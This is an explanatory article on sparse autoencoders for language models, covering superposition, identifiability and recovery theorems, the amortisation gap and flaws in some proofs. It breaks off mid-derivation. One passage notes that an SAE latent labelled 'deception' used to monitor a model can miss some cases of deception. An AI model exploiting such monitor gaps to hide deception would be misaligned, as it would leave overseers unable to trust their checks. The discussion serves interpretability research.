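# Sparse autoencoders for language models: what theory guarantees and what training delivers

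## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what could be guaranteed about it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as French text or a polite refusal. If so, they can see which concepts are present while the model processes a given word, and sometimes strengthen or weaken a concept. Research groups have published SAEs for several families of open language models, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

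The usual ways of training SAEs have not been proved to find the right directions, though since 2025 several groups have proved theorems that go part of the way. Which directions count as "right" depends on how one assumes language models store concepts, so that assumption needs explaining first.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called the activation, which is often a few thousand numbers long. The individual entries of an activation are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things.

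*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the explanation that most later work builds on. In this explanation, a feature is a direction in activation space and need not line up with any single entry of the activation vector. When several features are active at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Word embeddings are a familiar precedent, since subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

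A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are *nearly* perpendicular. Superposition is the use of these overlapping directions to store more features than there are dimensions. It causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were often active, but began to store extra ones along overlapping directions when features were rare. The researchers added that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

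Theorists turn the picture into a data model:

$$x = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + \dots + h_n v_n$$

Here $x$ is an activation, the $v_i$ are the feature directions, and the coefficients $h_i$ are zero or positive, with only a few of them nonzero for any one token. The number of features $n$ may be much larger than $d$. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that leads up to the word "burglary". The activation just before that word is a mixture of a "muddy footprint" direction, a "broken window" direction, and the directions of any other active features. The researcher sees only the activations and has to work out both the directions and the coefficients. Doubling $v_i$ and halving $h_i$ leaves $x$ unchanged, as does renumbering the features. This ambiguity is harmless, and "recovering the features" always means recovering them up to order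 and scale.

Banning negative coefficients is a choice, which Chen and colleagues defend by arguing that the opposite of a feature would often be a different or even contradictory concept. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prefer to allow either sign, as classical work on the problem does.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a list of $M$ numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation:

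$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the value of one latent, the basic unit of an SAE. A latent has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that detects something in the activation, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction, that it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the values to zero. The decoder directions together are called the dictionary, and $z$ is called the code. Ideally, the decoder directions match the $v_i$ and the code matches the $h_i$. Nobody knows $n$ for a real model, so $M$ is a setting that researchers choose. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried about 16,000 and about 65,000 latents on the smallest of the Qwen3 models they studied.

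Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small on average over many tokens. This loss does not include the true features, and good reconstruction alone is not evidence that the SAE has found them. For example, an SAE could have two latents for each of the $d$ entries of the activation, one that copies the entry when it is positive and one that copies it when it is negative. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly but reveal nothing about the true features. It would also have roughly $d$ latents active on every token. Limiting the number of active latents rules out such copying and should favour directions that really do occur a few at a time.

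There are three common ways to impose the limit. An L1 SAE uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds a penalty $\lambda \sum_j |z_j|$ on total activation to the loss. The penalty falls when latents switch off, but it also falls when active latents shrink, so L1 SAEs tend to underestimate how strongly a feature is present. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the $K$ largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the number of active latents is $K$ however complicated the token is. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, keeps values above it unchanged and sets the others to zero. Its penalty counts the active latents directly. Because that count changes in jumps, ordinary gradients can't be used to learn the thresholds, and training has to use an approximate gradient instead.

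All three compute the code in a single pass. Sparse coding, an older method, searches separately for each activation to find the few dictionary directions that reconstruct it best. This search is slow, and solving it exactly is intractable in general. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that a learned encoder is fast but may not return the exact solution of the sparse-coding problem. The resulting error is called the amortisation gap.

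### Three features in a plane

A small example, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows how the encoder can undo superposition. Take three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

These three features share two dimensions, so their directions must overlap, and the inner product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the activation is $x = v_1$. Suppose the SAE uses the true directions in both encoder and decoder, with no biases. The encoder takes the inner product of $x$ with each direction and gets $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the code is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the decoder returns exactly $v_1$.

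Without the cut, the decoder would add up $v_1 - \tfrac12 v_2 - \tfrac12 v_3$. Since $v_2 + v_3 = -v_1$, the result would be $1.5\,v_1$ instead of the true activation, $v_1$. With the cut, the reconstruction is correct for any positive value of the feature. When that value is 1, TopK with $K = 1$ gives the same code, and so does JumpReLU with any threshold between 0 and 1. An L1 penalty makes the first latent slightly too small. If that latent has value $a$, the loss is $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is therefore smallest when the latent is 0.9, although the feature's true value is 1.

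The example works because only one feature is active at a time. The same three directions can give a wrong code when several features are active together.

### Measuring a trained SAE

Two numbers describe how well an SAE does its immediate job. L0 is the number of latents active on an input, usually given as an average over many inputs; He and colleagues trained SAEs with targets of 80 and 160. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

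$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An SAE that returned the mean every time would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Allowing more active latents generally makes reconstruction easier, so researchers read the two numbers together.

To compare a latent with a feature, which neither number does, theorists use the cosine of the angle between the latent's direction $w$ and the feature's direction $v$, which is $w \cdot v / (\|w\|\,\|v\|)$. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the conventional test, which finds the decoder direction that best matches each true feature and counts the feature as recovered if the cosine exceeds a threshold. In one of their synthetic experiments, Chen and colleagues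 set the threshold at 0.946, an angle of about 19 degrees. The choice of threshold matters because a cosine of 0.6 may sound high but means an angle of 53 degrees. Nelson and colleagues treat a dictionary that matches another only that well as essentially unidentified.

This measure requires the true features and codes, which are known only for synthetic data. On a real language model, researchers can still use cosine similarity to compare the latents of one SAE with those of another.

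### Five things a theorem could guarantee

"This method recovers the features" is an ambiguous claim, and recent theorems do not all prove the same version of it.

The most basic guarantee is that the activations allow only one set of features, up to order and scale. This property, called identifiability, depends on the data and not on the SAE, and it can fail in simple ways. If two features always appear together in the same proportion, no method can distinguish them from a single feature pointing along their sum. Chen and colleagues prove that a dataset determines its features, to a close approximation, under conditions that include few features per activation, little co-occurrence between any two features, and nearly perpendicular directions. Their result leaves one further ambiguity, because another description of the same data may split a feature into several pieces that combine to reproduce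 it.

A theorem may instead concern the training objective and show that the loss is lowest at the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for features so rare that practically every activation contains at most one, provided that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. This holds because, as with the three vectors in the plane, ReLU keeps the active feature's own inner product and sets all the others, which are zero or negative, to zero. The paper also proves that, with exactly as many latents as features, no other solution does equally well. This second result matters because *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025), which studies a broader class of SAEs whose encoder and decoder need not share weights, gives solutions with almost no loss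 whose latents match no true feature.

Even if the true features are the only lowest point of the loss, training may not reach them. Tang and colleagues show this with a minimal example of two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while the other never activates. The loss is 1 where 0 is possible, but every gradient is zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. A recovery guarantee is a proof that a stated training algorithm finds the true features when the data meet stated conditions. Because training can get stuck, such a proof has to follow the algorithm from its starting weights onwards. Chen and colleagues give one for a simplified version of a training method they designed. Under their conditions, every feature ends up with at least one latent pointing almost exactly along it.

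Even with the right directions, an encoder may not compute the right code for every input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no fixed nonlinearity lets the encoder produce the correct code for every sparse input once two or more features may be active, even in cases where a slower solver would find the code exactly. This is because, before the nonlinearity, the encoder's $M$ outputs are all linear functions of the same $d$ numbers, so they fill only a $d$-dimensional slice of an $M$-dimensional space. The theorem does not rule out encoders that are accurate on a narrower range of inputs, such as those with a single active feature.

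The last version drops the ground truth and requires only that two runs agree. Nelson and colleagues define an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, yield almost the same dictionary and almost the same codes, up to the order and sign of the latents. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two SAEs can share every direction and reconstruct equally well but assign different codes to the same inputs, so the definition needs both conditions. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should prioritize this kind of consistency. Researchers can check for it on a real language model by training an SAE twice, without knowing the model's true features. If the two runs disagree, at least one missed those features, but agreement doesn't guarantee that either found them, because both may have made the same mistake.

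None of these guarantees implies that the language model uses the features. An activation can carry information that no later layer acts on, and a perfect SAE would still recover it as a feature. Shi and colleagues therefore place identifying a direction and showing its causal role at different levels in their scale of claims about features. Showing a causal role requires an experiment that changes the feature and observes how the model's behavior changes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* also reports the reverse case, in which a latent that never activates for a feature can still steer it with high specificity.

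### Where a missing guarantee matters

People use SAEs to label what a model represents, trace how one concept leads to another inside it, monitor for concepts they are worried about, remove knowledge, and steer behaviour. How well SAEs serve these purposes has to be tested by experiment, but the need for a guarantee differs from one use to another.

Steering depends least on whether latents match true features. To look for refusal latents in Qwen3 models, He and colleagues took a refused request for hacking instructions and noted which latents activated often and strongly on the words of the refusal. They then intervened on selected latents and counted how many responses contained phrases such as "I'm sorry". If the model starts refusing, the intervention has worked, whether or not the latent matches a true feature.

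An explanation has no such outside check. Someone who says that a model gave an answer *because* a certain concept was active is making a claim about the model. If a second SAE trained with a different random seed would have produced a different concept and explanation, that claim depends partly on the seed. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for such work, since two incompatible accounts of the mechanism cannot both be correct. Monitoring carries a further risk. If a latent labelled "deception" covers only some cases of deception, it will stay at zero on the others, and a reader who trusts the label will conclude that nothing is wrong.

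## Why do the older theorems on dictionary learning not cover sparse autoencoders?

An SAE is meant to find unknown directions from many samples, each a sparse sum of those directions. The neuroscientists Olshausen and Field formalised this problem in 1997, and researchers now call it dictionary learning. Between 2009 and 2015, theorists proved that particular algorithms recover the true dictionary under stated conditions.

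None of these theorems applies to SAEs as people now train them. Some of the mismatches are fairly easy to repair, but three are serious. Most of the theorems allow only a handful of active features per sample. Their algorithms need either a good starting guess or a special procedure that SAE training lacks. These algorithms can also use a solver to work out each code, whereas an SAE must compute it in one pass.

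### When there are as many features as dimensions

If the samples are the columns of a matrix $X$ and their codes are the columns of $H$, then $X = DH$, where the columns of the dictionary $D$ are the feature directions. Practitioners usually look for $D$ and $H$ by alternating minimisation, in which they look for sparse codes with the dictionary fixed, then adjust the dictionary with the codes fixed. This often works, but the combined problem is not convex, so the search can settle in a local minimum, a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

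Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, asked whether the true dictionary is at least one of these minima. Their criterion is the total absolute value of the codes, minimised over all pairs of dictionaries and codes that reproduce $X$ exactly with unit-length directions. It is similar to the L1 SAE's loss, but noiseless. They assumed a square dictionary, with as many features as dimensions. Each entry of a code is nonzero with probability $p$, independently of the others, and nonzero entries are Gaussian. Under this model the true dictionary is a local minimum with high probability, provided that its directions overlap little enough and that the number of samples is at least a constant times $n \log n$. The theorem allows more overlap when the codes are sparser, but it only helps a search that starts near the true dictionary. In two-dimensional simulations they typically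 found no other minima, but they did not prove that there are none.

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, gave an efficient algorithm that needs no starting guess. Each row of $H$ lists one feature's coefficients across all the samples. Because $D$ is square and invertible, every row of $H$ is some weighted sum of the rows of $X$. Mixing two rows of $H$ produces a row with more nonzero entries, so the sparsest combinations of the rows of $X$ should be the rows of $H$ themselves. The algorithm looks for them by solving, for each sample $r$,

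$$\min_w \|w^\top X\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r^\top w = 1,$$

and then keeps the sparsest independent solutions. This is a linear program, so it has no bad local minima to get stuck in. If the codes are random and symmetric around zero, the method recovers $D$ and $H$ exactly with high probability, as long as each sample has at most about $\sqrt d$ nonzero coefficients and the number of samples is at least of order $d^2 \log^2 d$. Spielman and colleagues also proved that the method fails once a sample has more than about $\sqrt{d \log d}$ of them.

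In their simulations, two popular alternating methods sometimes got stuck even with quite sparse codes and five restarts of each method, so the guarantee had some practical value. But it requires $D$ to be square. Under superposition, $H$ has more rows than $X$, and combinations of the $d$ rows of $X$ cannot produce all $n$ rows of $H$.

### Coherence and restricted isometry

Under superposition, a theorem needs some limit on how much the directions overlap. The simplest measure is mutual coherence, the largest overlap between any two unit-length directions:

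$$\mu_{\max} = \max_{i \neq j} |\langle v_i, v_j \rangle|$$

The three vectors in the plane have coherence $\tfrac12$. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, call a dictionary $\mu$-incoherent if no two of its vectors overlap by more than $\mu/\sqrt d$. For activations with 4,096 entries and $\mu = 1$, the cosine between any two vectors can be at most 1/64, which means an angle of at least 89 degrees. They cite an earlier result for the easier problem where the dictionary is known. If a code has at most $k = \sqrt d/(2\mu)$ nonzero entries, it is the only code that sparse for its activation, and a linear program finds it.

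Coherence only looks at pairs. The restricted isometry property looks at whole combinations, and requires that the dictionary roughly preserve the length of every code $h$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries:

$$(1-\delta)\|h\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dh\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\|h\|^2$$

Suppose this holds with $2k$ in place of $k$, for some $\delta$ below 1. Two distinct codes that each have $k$ nonzero entries differ in at most $2k$ entries, so $D$ cannot map their difference to zero. The two codes therefore give different activations, so the activation of such a code determines it.

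Checking a dictionary for low coherence is practical, since 65,000 directions form about two billion pairs and each pair takes one inner product. Checking restricted isometry directly means checking every set of $k$ directions, and with $k = 80$ there are about $10^{266}$ of them. Random directions satisfy restricted isometry with high probability, but that result doesn't apply to a trained dictionary, because its directions aren't random.

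Restricted isometry is the condition that would come closest to covering real SAEs. With $k = 80$ active features and $\mu = 1$, the coherence result requires 25,600 dimensions, more than most language models have. The restricted isometry result requires a constant times $k \log(n/k)$ dimensions, which is about 540 times that constant for $n = 65{,}000$ features. Nelson and colleagues propose checking restricted isometry only on combinations of latents that actually occur.

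### Recovering more features than dimensions

Alternating minimisation has to find both the dictionary and the codes. Either would be easy to find given the other, but neither is known at the start. Arora and colleagues addressed this in 2013 by first working out which samples share a feature. The inner product of two samples is a sum of terms, one for each pairing of an active feature in the first with an active feature in the second. If the samples have no feature in common, incoherence keeps every term small, and positive and negative terms tend to cancel. A large inner product therefore indicates a shared feature. The algorithm links samples with large inner products in a graph and finds overlapping clusters, each containing the samples in which one feature is active. Within a cluster, the samples vary most along that feature's direction, so the algorithm can estimate the direction from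 them. A final round of alternating steps refines the estimate.

This takes polynomial time and recovers every direction to any desired accuracy. The dictionary must be incoherent, the nonzero coefficients must have mean zero and magnitudes bounded away from zero, and each sample can have at most about $\sqrt d/(\mu \log d)$ active features.

*Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2013) analyses alternating minimisation. Each round finds the codes by minimising their total absolute value, sets small entries to zero, and refits the dictionary by least squares. The error at least halves each round if the dictionary satisfies restricted isometry, the number of active features per sample, $k$, is below about $d^{1/6}$, and the starting guess for every direction lies within $1/(2592k^2)$ of the truth. For $k = 4$, that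 is a distance of about 0.00002 between unit vectors. A starting guess that close has to come from another algorithm, such as the clustering one.

The theorem that comes nearest to neural network training is in Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*. Their starting point was an embarrassment: simple heuristics were faster than the algorithms with proofs, needed less data and gave better answers. They treated the heuristic as gradient descent on a convex function that the algorithm can't see, namely the reconstruction error computed with the true codes. Suppose that $w$ is the current estimate of a direction $v$ and that the algorithm moves it along $-g$. The proof shows that

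$$\langle g,\, w - v\rangle \;\ge\; \alpha\|w - v\|^2 + \beta\|g\|^2 - \epsilon$$

for some positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so each step points roughly towards the truth. With a small enough step size $\eta$, the squared error shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2\alpha\eta$ each time, until it reaches a floor of about $\epsilon/\alpha$. The starting guess only has to be within a constant divided by $\log d$ of the truth, and the paper supplies a procedure for finding one. The limit on active features is again about $\sqrt d/(\mu\log d)$.

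Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014) got past the square-root limit in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*. A sample's inner product with a true direction is usually small and occasionally large, and this pattern can be detected in high-order averages over the data. Their algorithm searches for directions with this pattern using a hierarchy of large convex programs. It doesn't need incoherence, and it works even when a small constant fraction of the features is active. However, it recovers the directions only approximately, and at that density its running time grows as $n^{O(\log n)}$. Barak and colleagues call it efficient only in the "theoretical/asymptotic sense". Arora and colleagues (2015) argue that most applications need an accuracy of about $1/k$, for which the running time becomes exponential.

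### Which mismatches with SAEs are serious?

Most of these theorems require coefficients that average zero, but SAE codes are never negative. This mismatch can be partly repaired. Barak and colleagues point out that subtracting one sample from another gives a new sample whose coefficients are symmetric around zero, though the new sample can have up to twice as many active features. The 2013 paper by Arora and colleagues also has a second theorem with no zero-mean condition, but it allows only about $d^{1/4}$ active features. Trained SAEs raise a subtler problem, because an SAE has to store both a direction and its opposite to represent a feature that can be positive or negative. Nelson and colleagues report that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs. The two directions in each pair have an absolute cosine near 1, which violates any coherence condition.

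The starting procedure in the 2015 paper works without being given the number of features, so not knowing that number isn't a complete barrier either. Noise isn't a barrier, because although Spielman and colleagues needed exact sums, later theorems allow Gaussian noise or codes that are only approximately sparse. It is less clear whether the theorems cover dictionaries as large as those of SAEs. They usually let $n$ grow in proportion to $d$ but don't specify how large the ratio may be in practice. One SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained has 16,896 latents for 768 dimensions, a ratio of 22.

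The limit on the number of active features is harder to avoid. For activations with 4,096 entries, ignoring constants and taking $\mu = 1$, the limit is 64 for Spielman and colleagues, about 8 for the main theorems of both Arora papers, and 4 for Agarwal and colleagues. He and colleagues aimed for 80 and 160, which exceed all of these limits. Including the constants widens the gap. Taken literally, those in Agarwal and colleagues' theorem require more than two billion dimensions even if only one feature is active at a time. Constants in such proofs are often very loose, so this figure is a poor guide to when the algorithm works. But the square-root limit may not be just an artefact of the proofs, since the 2015 paper remarks that alternating minimisation doesn't seem to work much beyond it in practice.

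SAEs are also trained differently from the classical algorithms. An SAE starts from random weights, with no clustering step to bring it near the true dictionary, and gradient descent adjusts its encoder and decoder together. Running the classical algorithms instead is unrealistic because, as Nelson and colleagues note, they don't scale to the millions or billions of tokens that SAEs train on. Even if training found the true dictionary, the SAE would still have to compute the codes.

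### Why one pass is not enough

Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse code from fewer measurements than the code has entries, when the dictionary is known. The amortisation gap theorem of O'Neill and colleagues covers the case where the dictionary satisfies restricted isometry and $d$ is at least $k\log(n/k)$ but smaller than $n$. Compressed sensing can recover the codes in this case, but a one-layer encoder must get some of them wrong once two features can be active together.

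To prove this, let $G = W_{\text{enc}}D$, so that $G_{ij}$ is the response of latent $i$, before the ReLU, to feature $j$ with value 1. If feature $j$ is active alone, latent $j$ must return 1, so $G_{jj} = 1$. The other latents must return 0, so $G_{ij} \le 0$ for every other $i$. If features $i$ and $j$ are both active with value 1, latent $i$ receives $1 + G_{ij}$, because the encoder's map is linear. Latent $i$ must still return 1, so $G_{ij} = 0$. The same holds for every pair, so $G$ must be the $n \times n$ identity matrix, which has rank $n$. But $G$ maps through a space of only $d$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $d$, a contradiction. The argument also applies to TopK and JumpReLU, because they too leave the values of active latents unchanged.

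With the three vectors in the plane, the encoder that worked before fails when $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both active at 1. It computes $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ for each of the first two latents and $-1$ for the third, so the code after the ReLU is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, half the correct values. A solver that tried each pair of directions would find $(1,1,0)$, the only non-negative code with at most two active entries that reconstructs the input.

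The theorem gives no size for the error, so an encoder could have an amortisation gap and still be accurate enough for most users.

### How large is the gap?

O'Neill and colleagues measured it on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. They scored each method by matching its learned latents to the true features and averaging the absolute correlation between them, where 1 is a perfect score. In separate experiments, they gave the methods the true codes, the true dictionary, or neither.

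An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's one-layer encoder when both were trained directly on the true codes. This is the cleanest test of the theorem because it involves no dictionary learning. The gap was slightly larger with 200 dimensions and 1,000 features, 20 of which were active at a time.

With the true dictionary fixed, encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE. The best score came from starting with the SAE's codes and optimising them for each input, which again suggests that the encoder is the weak part.

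When neither the codes nor the dictionary is given, as is the case for SAE users, sparse coding with an iterative solver recovered the codes more than 10% better than any other method. Sparse coding and the encoders with a hidden layer also found directions about 10% better than the SAE's. A weak encoder therefore appears to harm the dictionary as well, presumably because the decoder learns from the codes it receives. Across different numbers of features, dimensions and active features, sparse coding's advantage was largest where recovery should be possible according to compressed sensing theory, as the theorem would suggest.

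The last experiment used only 1,024 training samples, and O'Neill and colleagues left TopK and JumpReLU SAEs to future work. They describe drawing the nonzero coefficients from a standard normal distribution, which would make half of them negative. Encoders that end in a ReLU can't output negative numbers, which may partly explain why scores stayed well below 1, at around 0.6 with known codes and 0.75 with a known dictionary.

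O'Neill and colleagues also compared three encoders on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, training each on 406 million tokens. Reconstruction error is a fraction, and lower is better. For the interpretability score, GPT-4o explained 500 latents from each encoder, and a second instance of GPT-4o used each explanation to predict where the latent would activate.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Average active latents | Latents that never activate | Median interpretability score |
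|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (SAE) | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative solver, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19, after removing tiny values | none | about 0.6 |

In the GPT-2 experiment, the encoder with a hidden layer did best on error and interpretability, though twice as many of its latents were dead (never activated). The iterative solver, which did best on synthetic data, had the worst reconstruction but also used the fewest latents. O'Neill and colleagues attribute its low interpretability score to poor tuning. That is plausible, but it means the experiment supports richer encoders in general more than the solvers that the classical theorems assume.

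There is also evidence that a one-pass encoder can do very well on a dictionary that suits it. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) trained a compressing matrix and a one-layer TopK encoder together, with the true codes as the target. They trained two such systems from different random seeds, then used the codes recovered from one to predict the compressed activity of the other. The predictions explained nearly all of the variation wherever recovery is possible according to compressed sensing theory. The theorem allows such near-perfect results, but joint training let the directions adapt to the encoder, whereas an SAE has to work with the directions a language model already has.

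### Encoders that correct themselves

The classical remedy is older than the theorem. In 2010 Gregor and LeCun proposed an encoder that revises its answer over a fixed number of steps:

$$z^{(t+1)} = \sigma\!\left(W x + S z^{(t)}\right)$$

The matrix $S$ feeds the current code back in to correct for interference between latents, and training fits both $W$ and $S$ to examples. In the plane, with $W = D^\top$, $S = I - D^\top D$ and ReLU as $\sigma$, one more step takes the faulty code $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ to $(\tfrac34,\tfrac34,0)$, and the next gives $(\tfrac78,\tfrac78,0)$. The error halves at each step, so the code approaches $(1,1,0)$. The rank argument no longer applies, because the nonlinearity now acts between linear maps as well as after them.

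Nelson and colleagues interpret Gregor and LeCun's work as evidence that a near-linear encoder is too weak to learn the usual sparse-coding solutions, even when it can train on correct ones. A multistep encoder needs more computation for every activation, and researchers have since tested one on language models.

### Early theorems about autoencoders

A few theorists did study one-pass autoencoders on data from the classical model. Rangamani, Mukherjee and co-authors published one such analysis in 2018, which is also a chapter of Mukherjee (2020), *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning*. They proved that a layer of ReLUs can recover which entries of a sparse code are nonzero (its support), and that, near the true dictionary, the gradient of the autoencoder's squared reconstruction loss becomes very small as the number of latents grows.

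O'Neill and colleagues explain why such results are compatible with their own theorem. The earlier work, including a 2019 analysis of gradient descent by Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, assumes random codes and weights already close to the true dictionary, and it guarantees success with high probability on typical inputs.

Those assumptions leave out the hard part of SAE training. Knowing which latents should be active doesn't give their values. A tiny gradient near the true dictionary means training would move away from it slowly, if at all, but gradients are also tiny at saddle points and poor local minima. The result therefore doesn't establish that the true dictionary has the lowest loss, or that gradient descent starting from random weights would get near it.

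## Does the lowest training loss mean the true features were found?

The lowest training loss usually doesn't mean the true features were found. The loss measures how well an SAE reproduces activations, and several dictionaries can reproduce the same activations equally well. When concepts are nested or correlated, a dictionary that mixes features can have a lower loss than the true one. Training may also stop before it reaches the lowest loss.

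### A perfectly trained SAE can return the wrong code

Cui and colleagues study an SAE with no biases or sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder share weights. Each feature is active with probability $1-S$, independently of the others. Features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, like those in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. For these shapes, Cui and colleagues state a closed-form optimum in which the latents are the true directions. The code is $\text{ReLU}(D^\top x)$, where $D$ is the matrix of true directions.

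Cui and colleagues give two examples in which this code is wrong. In the first, three features share two dimensions. Feature 1 has a dimension to itself, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other. If the true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, features 2 and 3 largely cancel, and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), an error they call feature shrinking. It makes feature 1 appear to be the strongest, although feature 2 is.

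The second example uses the three vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart, with the true code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The inner products of the activation with the three directions are

$$0.7 - \tfrac{0.5 + 0.3}{2} = 0.3, \qquad 0.5 - \tfrac{0.7+0.3}{2} = 0, \qquad 0.3 - \tfrac{0.7+0.5}{2} = -0.3$$

so the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). Two of the three active features have disappeared, which Cui and colleagues call feature vanishing.

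Only part of this is due to the SAE. The three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every entry of the true code, (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), gives a second code, (0.4, 0.2, 0), that produces the same activation. No method that is given only the activation could tell the two codes apart. The second is the only non-negative code that produces this activation with at most two active features, so it is the natural result for a method that looks for sparse codes. The table splits each feature's loss of strength into the part due to this ambiguity and the part due to the SAE.

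| Feature | True value | Sparsest code that fits | SAE's code | Hidden by the data | Lost by the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The values are too low by 1.2 in total, and 0.9 of that could not be recovered from the activation. The remaining 0.3 is an amortisation gap. Gregor and LeCun's multistep encoder would close this gap, since its repeated corrections converge to (0.4, 0.2, 0) here. In the first example, the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly, so all of the error is unrecoverable. Any values of features 2 and 3 that differ by 0.2 would have given the same activation.

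These errors barely change the training loss. If $e$ is the difference between the true code and the SAE's code, the squared error in the code is $\|e\|^2$, but the reconstruction error is $\|De\|^2$. In the second example, these are 0.5 and 0.03. With more features than dimensions, some nonzero errors $e$ always satisfy $De = 0$, so they add nothing to the reconstruction error. Cui and colleagues propose narrowing the gap between the two errors by weighting some dimensions more heavily in the loss, but errors with $De = 0$ still add nothing, whatever the weights.

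### The true directions may not be optimal

The closed-form optimum is correct for opposite pairs, where the true directions reconstruct every activation exactly. It is wrong for the three vectors in the plane once two features can be active together. In the earlier example with $v_1$ and $v_2$ both active at 1, the SAE reproduces only half of the activation. Making all the weights slightly larger would improve that reconstruction. Activations with a single feature would no longer be reconstructed exactly, but for a small enough change this raises the loss much less than the improvement lowers it. The true directions at unit length therefore don't minimise the loss. The proof wrongly treats an average reconstruction error of zero as enough for a minimum, when errors can average to zero even if each one is large.

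The theorem also allows extra latents. With four, the SAE can use two per axis and copy every activation, as described earlier. This works for any pair of perpendicular axes, so the loss doesn't favor directions that match the features. The paper's pessimistic conclusion therefore stands despite the error in the proof, and the problem affects the dictionary as well as the codes.

### Features that almost never meet

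Cui and colleagues' positive result, for directions with no positive inner products, holds only as $S$ approaches 1, which is a very demanding condition. If there are many features and an activation contains 0.1 features on average, about 90% of activations contain no feature, 9% contain one, and 0.5% contain two or more. By contrast, He and colleagues trained their SAEs to use 80 or 160 latents per token. In a simulation with 200 features in 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues found that each latent responded to fewer features as the features became rarer. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't show how rare features must be in practice.

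Their uniqueness theorem, for SAEs with exactly as many latents as features, is false as stated. The proof works through the case of two perpendicular features and then extends the conclusion to all dictionaries without further argument. The three vectors in the plane are a counterexample. Take three latents that point directly away from the features:

$$w_1 = -\sqrt2\,v_1, \quad w_2 = -\sqrt2\,v_2, \quad w_3 = -\sqrt2\,v_3$$

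When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the first latent receives $-\sqrt2$ and stays at zero. The other two each receive $\sqrt2/2$. The decoder adds them up:

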